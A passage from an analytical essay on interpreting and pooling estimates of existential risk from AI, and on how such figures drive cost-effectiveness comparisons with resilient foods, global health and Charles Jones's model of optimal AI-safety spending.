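A few high answers then account for most of the result. The person who said 50% contributes 76% of the mean of 13.2%. Without that person the mean is 4.0%, and without the person who said 0.1% it is 16.5%. A decision worth millions could therefore depend on how much a funder trusts the one person who gave the highest answer. To bring the mean down to 7%, the funder would have to cut that answer's weight from 20% to about 6.5%.

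The calculation also assumes that the grant removes the same fraction of the risk whichever estimate is right. If the risk is 50% because the problem is extremely hard, a grant might achieve less. Suppose it would remove 1% of the risk if any of the four lower estimates is right but only 0.1% if the highest is. The expected benefit then falls by about two thirds, and the highest estimate no longer accounts for most of it.

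Funders can also choose not to pool the estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods that represent a group's opinion as a range, which in the example would run from 0.1% to 50%. The range shows the disagreement, but it doesn't settle whether to make a grant that is worthwhile if the risk is 10% but wasteful if it is 1%.

### Three meanings of "upper bound"

A 7% upper bound can describe one person's uncertainty. Someone might give a best estimate of 2% or 3% and be 95% confident that a perfectly informed and careful judge would say no more than 7%. The 7% is then the 95th percentile of their own uncertainty.

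An upper bound can also be the highest answer in a group, which depends heavily on who is in the group. The highest final estimate among the sceptics in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues was 2%, while the highest in published lists of individual estimates is 99.9%. Adding people to a group can raise the highest answer but never lower it. The spread of a group's answers also doesn't measure any member's uncertainty, since five people who all say 5% may each be very unsure.

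The third kind of upper bound is an argued maximum, which someone derives from premises. For example, extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes together, so anyone who puts the total at 6%, the experts' median in the 2022 tournament, can't consistently put extinction from AI at 7%. The argument is valid, but the bound is only as reliable as the evidence for the 6%, and it doesn't cover futures in which people survive but are no longer in control.

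### A 5% ceiling built from 29 other disasters

Another entrant in the Future Fund contest tried to derive a ceiling of about 5% on the risk of losing control of AGI, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The entrant listed 29 other ways humanity could come to a bad end, including asteroids, engineered viruses, hostile aliens and bulletproof dinosaurs. The argument then took four steps:

1. The chance that humanity meets some such end is at most 70%.
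2. Half of that belongs to causes nobody has thought of, which leaves 35% for AI and the 29 listed causes.
3. Nobody can be more than 80% sure that AI is likelier than any given item on the list, so on average 29 × 0.2 = 5.8 of the items are at least as likely as AI.
4. AI can therefore have at most one share in 6.8 of the 35%, and 0.35 / 6.8 is about 5%.

The 70% matters least, although it looks like the boldest assumption. Raising it to 100% lifts the ceiling only to 7.4%. The 80% limit matters much more, and the entrant gave no evidence for it. Most people are far more than 80% sure that AI is a more likely cause of extinction than bulletproof dinosaurs. At 95% the ceiling becomes 14%, and at 99% it becomes 27%.

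The result also depends on how finely the list divides the alternatives. Viruses, bacteria and fungi appear as three separate items. Splitting every item in two would nearly halve the ceiling, to 2.8%, without any change in the danger from AI. The same method would also put a 5% ceiling on any other item.

The fourth step also wrongly treats an average as if it applied in every case. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is likelier than all 29 other items and a 20% chance that it is likelier than none. The average number of items at least as likely as AI is still 5.8. But in the first case there are no such items, and AI could account for the whole 35%. The ceiling is then about 28%. The entrant assumed that the items were independent, but someone who has underestimated AI relative to asteroids has probably underestimated it relative to volcanoes too.

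Similar problems can affect more serious models. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which catastrophe requires several layers of protection to fail. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of working and are independent, all four will fail about 6% of the time. If they all depend on people noticing the danger in time, they could fail together 50% of the time.

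### What a 95th percentile of 7% implies

If the 7% is the 95th percentile of someone's uncertainty, a funder who wants to maximise expected value needs the mean of the same distribution, which the percentile alone doesn't determine. The mean could be as low as 0.05 × 7 = 0.35%, if 95% of the probability is on a risk of zero and the rest is on 7%. It could be as high as 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 100 = 11.65%, if 95% of the probability is on a risk of 7% and the rest is on 100%. To narrow this range, we have to assume a shape for the distribution.

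The beta distribution is a common choice. It covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), and its mean is a / (a + b). With a = 1.2 and b = 15, most of the probability lies at low values, with a long tail towards higher ones. The mean is 1.2 / 16.2, or 7.4%, and the 95th percentile is 20%. Multiplying every value by 0.35 lowers the 95th percentile to 7% and the mean to about 2.6%.

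If this shape is right, a funder who treats a 95th percentile of 7% as the estimate itself would overstate the risk by a factor of about 2.7. A funder could also make the opposite mistake of treating 7% as the upper bound of the original distribution, which has a mean close to 7% and an upper bound of 20%.

Both means are lower than those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which ranged from 9% to 19.4% depending on the question. The scaled distribution's mean of 2.6% is less than a third of the lowest survey mean. The original distribution's mean is closer, but its upper tail is thinner than that of the researchers' answers. Only 5% of the distribution lies above 20%, while at least a quarter of those who answered the undated extinction question said 19% or more.

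The tail is also the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a funder's 95th percentile is 7%, the values below it average 2%, and the values above it average 50%. The mean is 4.4%, and more than half of it comes from values above 7%. Even a careful estimate of the 95th percentile therefore gives almost no information about the part of the distribution that matters most to the decision.

### Who answers, and who has copied whom

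Since the mean depends so much on high answers, it also depends on how many worried people take part. Suppose every worried person in a group answers 20% and every sceptic answers 0.12%, the final medians for the two sides in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues. The mean is about 2% if the group has ten sceptics for every worried person, and about 18% if it has ten worried people for every sceptic.

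Results from real surveys vary about as much, depending on whom they include. Surveys of people who work on existential risk or AI safety have found medians of 25% to 30%, although not all of the surveys asked strictly about extinction. People who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it, so we'd expect high estimates from this group even if the danger were small. But the group also includes the people who have studied the problem longest, and leaving them out would be another kind of selection.

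Elkin and Pettigrew call two people "epistemic peers" if they are equally good judges and have the same evidence. Some philosophers hold that when peers disagree, we should treat each as equally likely to be right. This principle would support giving their estimates equal weight, but it offers little help with AI risk, where people disagree about who the good judges are.

Respondents also influence one another. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Bates searched for step-by-step models of AI catastrophe and found 11, all of them either Carlsmith's original or reviews that kept his steps and changed the probabilities. If those steps leave something out, all 11 estimates are wrong in the same way.

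Dependence makes a large survey less informative than it looks. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, then n respondents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of just 0.1, the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' undated extinction question would be worth about ten. Surveying a million more would barely help, because the figure can never exceed 1 / r. A small margin of error shows that another sample of the same researchers would probably give a similar mean, but they may all have read the same books and made the same mistake.

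Dependence also affects what we should conclude when people agree. If two people each say 5% based on the same evidence, the second answer adds little, and 5% is a sensible result. If they have independent evidence, the result depends on what each believed before seeing it. Combining their evidence gives about 22% if both started at 1%, but about 1% if both started at 20%. Dietrich and List accordingly favour geometric pooling for shared information and multiplying the probabilities for private information. Surveys of AI risk record people's final estimates but rarely their earlier beliefs or the evidence that changed their minds, so a funder usually can't tell which of these situations applies.

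## How the risk figure enters a comparison between causes

The 7% upper bound comes from a model that compares AI safety research with preparations for feeding people if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocks the sun. In an early version of the model, the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI had a mean of about 4% and ran from 1.3% at the 5th percentile to 7% at the 95th, so the model allowed for a risk above 7%. The 7% figure described the risk that would remain after all the safety work expected in the future.

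To compare AI safety with another cause, a funder converts the probability of an AI catastrophe into an amount of good per dollar. The funder can then calculate the break-even risk, the AI risk at which a dollar for AI safety does as much good as a dollar for the alternative. After that, the funder only needs to judge whether AI risk is higher or lower than the break-even risk, not estimate it exactly.

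### Which version has the 7%

The AI half of the model came from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which in 2017 estimated what donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would achieve. The estimate drew on earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. David Denkenberger, of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), reused this half unchanged, including its range of 1.3% to 7%, in his first comparison with food.

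Later versions of the comparison modelled AI safety differently. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with preparations for a collapse of the power grid. They removed one way of calculating AI risk, raised the assumed cost of a safety researcher and estimated the value of one more researcher instead of the average one. They report that these changes roughly doubled their estimate of AI safety's cost-effectiveness.

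Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, returned to food and estimated AI risk in two ways. One was a direct estimate, with a 5th percentile of 0.8%, a 95th percentile of 20% and a mean of 8%, which they had raised from the original model. The other multiplied the total existential risk over the next 100 years (mean 16%) by the share of it that comes from AI (mean 26%). They gave this method twice the weight of the direct estimate because splitting the question forces people to think harder about it. The combined mean is

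(2/3 × 16% × 26%) + (1/3 × 8%) ≈ 5.4%.

Anyone who cites 7% as this model's upper bound is therefore using a figure its authors later replaced with a much higher one. The mean, which matters more to a funder, rose far less, from about 4% to 5.4%.

### From a probability to a gain per dollar

Resilient foods are those people could produce with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, some bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and factories can extract sugar from plant fibre. Seaweed and simple greenhouses in the tropics could also produce food in dim light. The world stores about half a year's food, but smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years. Denkenberger and colleagues considered spending up to about $100 million on planning, research and development so that countries could scale up these foods quickly.

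The two causes affect humanity's future in different ways, and nobody knows what that future is worth. The Oxford model tried to estimate its value. The 2022 version avoids the problem by measuring both causes as a share of that value. If the future is worth V, and a dollar adds a fraction g of its value through AI safety and a fraction h through food, the ratio of their benefits is

(h × V) / (g × V) = h / g,

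and V drops out. This works only if both fractions refer to the same future and the funder cares about the very long run.

For AI safety, the calculation starts with the 5.4% risk and asks how much of it more research would remove. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that about 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total amount of work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Spread over 500 additional researchers, that is 0.006% of the bad outcomes each. The first of them would do about 1.4 times as much as the average because returns diminish. Each new researcher also draws others into the field, so adding one person now eventually adds 2.3. A career costs about $6 million. Using the mean of each input,

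0.0544 × (0.03 / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 / 6,000,000 ≈ 1.75 × 10⁻¹².

One dollar thus preserves a little under two trillionths of the future's value. If every dollar did as much, a billion dollars would reduce the risk by 0.175 percentage points, from about 5.4% to about 5.3%.

The risk figure is one of six numbers in this formula, and doubling any of the four in the numerator has the same effect as doubling the risk. The cost of a career has affected the result more than the risk has. The Oxford model used a career cost of about $1.8 million. Raising that to $6 million cut the gain per dollar by about 70%, while raising the mean risk from 4% to 5.4% increased it by about 35%.

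Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favors AI safety in one respect. It includes the work of the people a new researcher attracts, but not the cost of paying them.

### Why the first dollar for food looks so good

The 2022 paper gives two sets of inputs for food. One combines Denkenberger's judgements with a survey of eight researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other comes from his co-author Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. The table shows the good done by a dollar spent on food as a multiple of the good done by a dollar spent on AI safety. The last row is a rough calculation from the rows above it, not a figure the authors published.

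| | Early version | 2022, survey inputs | 2022, Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AI risk | about 4% | about 5.4% | about 5.4% |
| First dollar for food | 60 | 400 | 100 |
| Average dollar for food | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Last dollar for food | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Break-even AI risk for the last dollar | 2% | 33% | 16% |

The "first" dollar means the next one that anyone gives, and the "last" is the 100 millionth. (For Sandberg's last dollar, the paper's text gives 3 and its table gives 4. The text fits better, because Sandberg's last dollar should do about a quarter as much good as his average dollar.)

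The gap between the first and last dollars comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent. Preparations for resilient foods had received less than $1 million when Denkenberger and colleagues wrote, so the 100 millionth dollar would do about a hundredth as much good as the next dollar spent at that time. They valued AI safety at a point where it had already received $3 billion, which matches the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. Much of the initial lead of resilient foods therefore comes from how little had been spent on them, and the lead shrinks as spending grows. Once spending reached $10 million, 400-fold and 100-fold leads would fall to about 40-fold and 10-fold.

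A cause can be better at the margin without being more important overall. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a draft of the 2021 paper, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues say AI safety matters more than preparing for a loss of industry and should receive more money in total, but the comparison concerns only where the next dollar should go.

### The break-even risk

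If everything else in the formula stays the same, the gain from a dollar spent on AI safety is proportional to the risk. The two causes therefore break even when the risk equals the model's 5.4% multiplied by the ratio of food's gain per dollar to AI safety's. That ratio is 6 with the survey inputs and 3 with Sandberg's, so the break-even risk is about 33% or 16%, respectively.

| AI risk | Gain per dollar for AI safety, in trillionths of the future's value | Lead of the last dollar for food (survey / Sandberg) | Lead of the first dollar for food (survey / Sandberg) |
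|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.8 | 13 / 6.5 | 870 / 220 |
| 7% | 2.3 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 310 / 78 |
| 16% | 5.2 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 136 / 34 |
| 25% | 8.1 | 1.3 / 0.7 | 87 / 22 |
| 34% | 10.9 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 64 / 16 |

In the 2022 model, the first dollar spent on food stays ahead of AI safety at any level of AI risk. Raising the risk from 5.4% to 100% would increase the gain from AI safety only about 18-fold, and food's first dollar would still be ahead by a factor of 22 or 5.

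The risk figure can decide which cause should get the last dollar. Someone who accepts 7% as a strict ceiling should prefer food even at the 100 millionth dollar, by a factor of at least 4.7 with the survey inputs and at least 2.3 with Sandberg's. Someone who holds 20%, the median of the worried participants in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, should prefer food with the survey inputs and AI safety with Sandberg's. At Carlsmith's original 5%, food is the better choice with both sets of inputs.

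In the early version, which is where the 7% comes from, the last dollar for food did half as much good as a dollar for AI safety, and the break-even risk was about 2%, far below 7%. The same 7% therefore favours AI safety in the early version and food in the later one, although the mean AI risk hardly changed. The biggest change was in the estimate of what food preparations achieve. The early version counted only cases in which civilisation collapses and never recovers, while the later one also included lasting damage by other routes, such as a traumatised society becoming more prone to totalitarian government.

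With logarithmic returns, the risk figure seems more useful for dividing money between the causes than for choosing only one. A higher AI risk lowers the amount that food should receive before money goes to AI safety, but not to zero. In the early version, that amount is about $50 million if the mean AI risk is 4%, about $29 million if it is 7%, and about $10 million if it is 20%.

### How easily the break-even moves

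The share of bad outcomes that more safety work would avert is much less certain than the risk itself. Denkenberger and colleagues put its 5th percentile at 0.1% and its 95th at 10%, a hundredfold range, compared with a 25-fold range for their direct estimate of AI risk. Surveys and tournaments have produced thousands of estimates of AI risk, but the estimate of this share rests on the judgement of a few people. The table shows how the published ratios change when one assumption is varied at a time.

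| Assumption changed in the 2022 model | Break-even risk, survey inputs | Break-even risk, Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16% |
| Doubling safety work averts 10% of bad outcomes | 10% | 5% |
| Doubling safety work averts 1% | 98% | 49% |
| Doubling safety work averts 0.1% | above 100% | above 100% |
| The pay of additional recruits counts as a cost | 75% | 38% |
| Smaller food shortages do as little lasting harm as Sandberg thinks | 13% | 16% |
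| Food preparations stay useful for 20 years | 33% | about 4% |

Two people who agree that the AI risk is 7% can still disagree about where to give. One thinks that doubling safety work would avert 10% of the bad outcomes and prefers AI safety to Sandberg's last dollar for food. The other thinks it would avert 1% and prefers food by a factor of seven. A more careful estimate of p(doom) wouldn't do much to resolve their disagreement.

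The last row of the table shows that it matters when advanced AI arrives, as well as how dangerous it is. In the survey inputs, food preparations stay useful for 20 years on average, partly because AGI might destroy humanity or bring technology that makes them unnecessary. Sandberg assumed 75 years, based on how often industries replace their equipment. A funder who expects AGI within 20 years should shorten Sandberg's figure, which alone lowers the break-even risk to about 4%. It would be slightly higher in the full model, where the yearly chance of nuclear war falls as peaceful years go by. People who expect AGI soon also tend to worry more about it, so both their timelines and their risk estimates count against spending the last dollar on food.

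Denkenberger and colleagues tested their result by moving the food inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety ranked above the first dollar spent on food. This took three changes with the survey inputs and five with Sandberg's. They didn't test the AI inputs this way, reasoning that the Oxford project had already examined the uncertainties in that half of the model.

A rough version of the missing test gives a similar answer. Suppose the AI risk is 20%, doubling safety work averts 10% of the bad outcomes, only 90 people are in the field, and each new researcher raises the total by five. AI safety then does about 148 times as much good as before, which is more than Sandberg's first dollar does. Also cutting the cost of a career to $3 million raises the multiple to 296, still below the 400-fold lead from the survey inputs. Each of these values is at the favourable end of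 its range, and they are very unlikely to all hold at once unless they are closely linked.

### What eight people thought about nuclear winter

The food inputs deserve at least as much suspicion as the AI inputs. ALLFED surveyed 32 researchers on global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two of those four had co-written the paper. One question was how much of the lasting harm from a nuclear war ALLFED's own work had already averted. The mean answer was 4%, for a programme that had cost less than $1 million. Sandberg's estimate was 0.4%.

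Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that ALLFED members probably overestimated both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods, and that the wording of the questions may have encouraged this. They point out that the survey still brought in views beyond their own, and that two of the four authors have also published on AI safety. They deliberately kept some inputs low. For example, the survey version counts only a nuclear war between Russia and the United States that starts by mistake, leaving out deliberate attacks and any war with China.

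The survey inputs are hard to reconcile with the AI half of the same model. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 0.6% a year and the resulting loss at 42% of humanity's long-run potential. For smaller disasters that suddenly cut the world's food output by about a tenth, the figures are 3% a year and 13%. The expected loss is

0.6% × 42% + 3% × 13% ≈ 0.64% a year,

which would add up to about 47% over a century if the yearly rates stayed constant. Yet the AI half puts the total existential risk from all causes over the same period at 16%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a partial loss of potential needn't be an existential catastrophe, and the model lowers the chance of nuclear war over time. Even so, it is strange for food disasters alone to cost three times as much as all existential catastrophes combined. Sandberg's inputs imply a loss of about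 3.5% over a century, which fits comfortably within the 16%. This is a reason to give his break-even risk of 16% more weight than the survey's 33%.

Most of the difference comes from the smaller shortages. The 13% loss is more than 400 times Sandberg's figure of 0.03%. A sudden 10% fall in food output could kill hundreds of millions of people by making food unaffordable for the poor, but humanity has recovered from terrible famines before. The survey respondents may have thought that such a shortage could lead to nuclear war. If so, its effect should be smaller than that of a war that has already begun, and a figure nearly a third as large as the one for war implies that the shortage would very often lead to war.

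Having food in reserve might also make a nuclear war more likely, because leaders would have less to fear from it. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated this effect from the Cold War. Scientists' warnings of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, and the superpowers cut their arsenals by about 20% before the Cold War ended. They estimate that the cuts reduced the damage a war could do by about 10%. Because a tenfold increase in perceived harm went with a 10% reduction in danger, they infer that reducing the perceived harm would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of food preparations. The survey version uses 4% to be cautious, and Sandberg used 0.4% because the Soviet Union's financial trouble may explain some of the cuts.

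One historical episode is weak evidence for this, but the conclusion is plausible. The bombs alone could kill a large part of a country's population, which should deter most leaders even if the survivors would have enough to eat. The effect would have to be many times larger than estimated to change the comparison with AI safety.

### The averages and the ratios don't match

The published ratios are themselves in doubt, because they are much smaller than the paper's average inputs imply. Denkenberger and colleagues report that preparing a year sooner would add 0.2% to the future's value on average with the survey inputs and 0.008% with Sandberg's. Multiplying by the number of years that the preparations stay useful, and dividing by their cost, gives the gain from an average dollar:

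- Survey inputs: 0.002 × 20 / 80,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰
- Sandberg's inputs: 0.00008 × 75 / 40,000,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

These gains are about 290 and 86 times the gain of 1.75 × 10⁻¹² for AI safety, but the paper gives ratios of 20 and 10. The published ratios would require a mean gain from AI safety between 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is above the paper's 95th percentile of 1 × 10⁻¹¹.

A mean can exceed the 95th percentile if a few values are enormous. The model draws each input at random thousands of times and averages the results, and the number of researchers is a likely source of enormous values. Denkenberger and colleagues give it a normal distribution with a 5th percentile of 90 and a 95th of 1,000, so about one in 40 draws would be below zero. Draws just above zero would represent a field with almost nobody in it, where one newcomer could do as much as hundreds of researchers elsewhere.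 Even if the model discards the negative draws, a few very small positive ones could dominate the average.

If this is the explanation, the published ratios make AI safety look more cost-effective than it is. With the averages instead, the last dollar for food would still be more cost-effective than the last dollar for AI safety at any AI risk up to 100%, under both sets of inputs. But more optimism about safety research, or a shorter useful life for food preparations, would shift the result toward AI safety. The break-even risk could plausibly be 4%, or there could be no level of risk at which the two causes break even, so learning that the AI risk is 3% rather than 7% would do little to show where the next dollar should go.

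Because their ratios are sensitive to extreme values, Denkenberger and colleagues consider it sounder to look at how often food was more cost-effective across the random draws. For the last dollar, this was true in 84% of draws with the survey inputs and 93% with Sandberg's. They add that these percentages leave out the possibility that the model is wrong, which they regard as the larger uncertainty.

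### When the likelier winner has the lower average

The 2021 comparison with a loss of industry shows how much the two measures can differ. Solar storms, cyberattacks or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could destroy power grids, and with them the industry that supplies fertiliser, fuel and transport. Denkenberger and colleagues considered a backup radio network, a set of tested instructions for making hand tools, and plans for moving people closer to food, at a cost of $30 million to $50 million.

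With Denkenberger's inputs, which draw partly on a poll at a conference for effective altruists, the last dollar for these preparations did 20 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety. With Sandberg's, it did one-twentieth as much. For the two causes to be equally cost-effective, the AI risk would have to be 20 times higher than the model's figure under Denkenberger's inputs, or 20 times lower under Sandberg's. They worked together on the paper and used the same AI estimates, so their judgements about power failures account for the whole 400-fold difference.

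With Sandberg's inputs, a dollar for these preparations did on average only a fifth as much good as a dollar for AI safety, but the preparations were the better choice in 76% of the random draws. The two results differ because AI safety usually achieves little in the model but occasionally achieves a great deal. Two funders who assume the same AI risk can therefore choose differently. One who wants the highest expected value would choose AI safety, while one who wants the best chance of having picked the better cause would choose the preparations.

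The choice between these aims is a matter of values and can't be resolved by better forecasts. Rethink Priorities has been developing a general tool for comparing causes, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, as part of a project that also considers alternatives to maximising expected value.

### Why compare food with AI safety at all

Denkenberger and colleagues chose AI safety for comparison because people who work on existential risk generally treat it as their top priority, so a cause that outperformed it might deserve to rank first. They used the Oxford model because they knew of no other credible public model of how AI safety work affects the long-run future.

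The first reason is sensible, but it makes the result only as good as the estimate for AI safety. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten, so is the comparison a funder would use. Denkenberger and colleagues note a related problem: the two halves have different structures. The AI half is based on the number of researchers, while the food half uses a direct estimate of how much harm $100 million would prevent. If people were too optimistic in the same way about both, the errors would partly cancel in the ratio, but there is less reason to expect that when the questions are so different.

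The model also treats the two catastrophes as independent. A nuclear war that destroyed industry would probably delay advanced AI by decades, or prevent it. Food preparations might be worth less than the model's estimate, because the civilisation they preserve could go on to face the danger from AI later. They might instead be worth more, if they preserve stable governments that manage AI better than the survivors of a famine would. Denkenberger and colleagues left these links to future work because they are difficult to model.

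### A lower bar for global health

The break-even risk depends on the alternative, and it falls sharply when the alternative is an ordinary charity. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people, as Denkenberger and colleagues assume when they count only people alive now. With their mean inputs, the cost of saving one life in expectation through AI safety is about

$3.45 / risk,

with the risk written as a fraction. That comes to about $63 at a risk of 5.4% and $49 at 7%. The paper's own range is wider, from $16 to $12,000 per life. For comparison, it cites estimates of $900 to $7,000 per life from the charity evaluator GiveWell for global health programmes, and $0.20 to $400 for food preparations aimed only at the smaller shortages.

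On these figures, AI safety breaks even with global health at a risk between 0.05% and 0.4%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is near the top of that range, and the AI experts' 3% is well above it. So if they accepted the rest of the model, even many people who think the danger from AI is very small would have reason to fund AI safety ahead of global health, without giving any weight to future generations.

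The model's other assumptions are harder to accept in this comparison than in the one with food, because GiveWell can draw on trials and records of deaths, while nobody has measured how much of the AI risk another researcher removes. If doubling safety work would avert only 0.1% of the bad outcomes, the low end of the authors' range, the break-even risk against global health rises to between 1.5% and 11.5%. A 7% risk falls between those figures, so whether AI safety is the better choice depends on which health programme it is compared with.

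## How much a society should spend at a given level of risk

Ranking causes helps a funder decide where to spend the next dollar, but a government also has to decide how much to spend in total. Economists usually start with what people already pay for their own safety. On that basis, a 7% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would justify enormous spending if the money reliably reduced the risk. As in the comparison with food, the result depends at least as much on how much the spending reduces the risk as on how large the risk is.

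### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and eliminating the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures how people trade money against small risks to themselves and doesn't put a price on any particular person.

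US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by observing, for example, how much more employers pay for dangerous work, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and removing a 7% risk is worth $700,000. US output is about $85,000 per person a year, so $700,000 is more than eight years of output per person.

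### Why multiplication fails at 7%

Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk can't necessarily pay 700 times as much to remove a risk 700 times as large. The first $1,000 might come out of a holiday budget, but later payments would come out of food and rent. To allow for this, economists use a utility function, which gives a person's well-being at each level of consumption. With the values Jones chose, it is

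u(c) = ū − 1/c,

where c is consumption, today's level counts as 1, and ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive. Halving consumption costs one unit of well-being, and halving it again costs two more.

At $56,000 of consumption a year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. A person who gives up a share s of one year's consumption to remove a risk p breaks even when

1/(1 − s) − 1 = 180 × p.

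If they spread the sacrifice evenly over ten years, 18 replaces 180.

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication, as a share of one year's consumption | Most a person would give up in a single year | Most a person would give up each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 15% |
| 7% | 1,260% | 93% | 56% |

The two methods agree for the smallest risk, the kind that the wage studies measure. At 7%, multiplication gives a sum that nobody could pay in a year. The utility function gives a sum that people could just about survive paying, and it would be worth paying only if it removed the whole risk.

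### Jones's model

Real spending would remove only part of the risk. In Jones's model, a society divides its income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Society chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, with c + x = y,

where δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the life that people would have after the period, and β discounts it because it comes later. Each extra dollar for safety lowers consumption now and raises the chance of having a future.

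The risk falls as spending grows, but more and more slowly. If society spends z years' worth of GDP in total, Jones's formula amounts to

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^z].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to about 0.63%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

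| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year of GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. Society should spend something only if the first dollar is worth more than the consumption it replaces. He approximates this condition as

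ξ × T × W > 1,

where W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. A typical 40-year-old would have about 30 years left when the danger arrived, worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

The recommended share rises more slowly than the risk, from 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% to 23.2% at 2%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline share would nearly double to 29.5%. More effective spending can raise or lower the share. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the share would fall to 12.5%, because society would need less money to get most of the benefit.

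### Why a third of the simulations recommend nothing

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He then did the same with a wider range for the risk.

| | Risk between 0% and 2% | Risk between 0% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recommended share of GDP | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Runs that recommend no spending | 33.1% | 12.8% |
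| Runs that recommend at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 86.5% |

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. In the baseline case, dividing just one of the three factors (the risk, φ or ξ) by five lowers the left side of the condition from 3 to 0.6, and the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Some zeros remain even when the risk can reach 10%, because there is no reason to spend money on a risk it can't reduce, even a large one.

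The mean combines these zeros with some very large budgets, so it isn't the typical recommendation. A government that doesn't know which run resembles the real world would have to choose the single budget that does best on average across all the runs. That is a different calculation, so the government can't simply adopt the mean.

### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

All these percentages appear much too high. In the baseline case, people give up 15.8% of their consumption each year for ten years, or about $88,000 per person in total, to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. According to the earlier table, people should give up at most 15% a year for ten years to remove the entire 1% risk, so they should not give up 15.8% to remove a third of it.

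The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years of income as one unit when calculating how much spending reduces risk, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. This makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost. Correcting this in the baseline case has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten.

| Risk without spending | Recommended share of GDP, Jones's method | Recommended share after the correction |
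|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 7% | about 36% | about 12% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

After the correction, society should spend money only if the risk is above about 2.4%, ten times the original model's threshold. By a rough calculation, the best level of spending would be zero in about 85% of the simulations with risks up to 2%, and in about half of those with risks up to 10%. Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. That conclusion holds only if the risk is higher, the spending is more effective or people have some concern for future generations.

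The correction also makes the estimate of risk more important. A government using the original method would spend heavily whether the risk was 1% or 7%, but with the corrected method it would spend nothing at 1% and an eighth of the economy at 7%, if it accepted Jones's assumptions about how effectively spending reduces the risk.

### When it would be better not to build the AI

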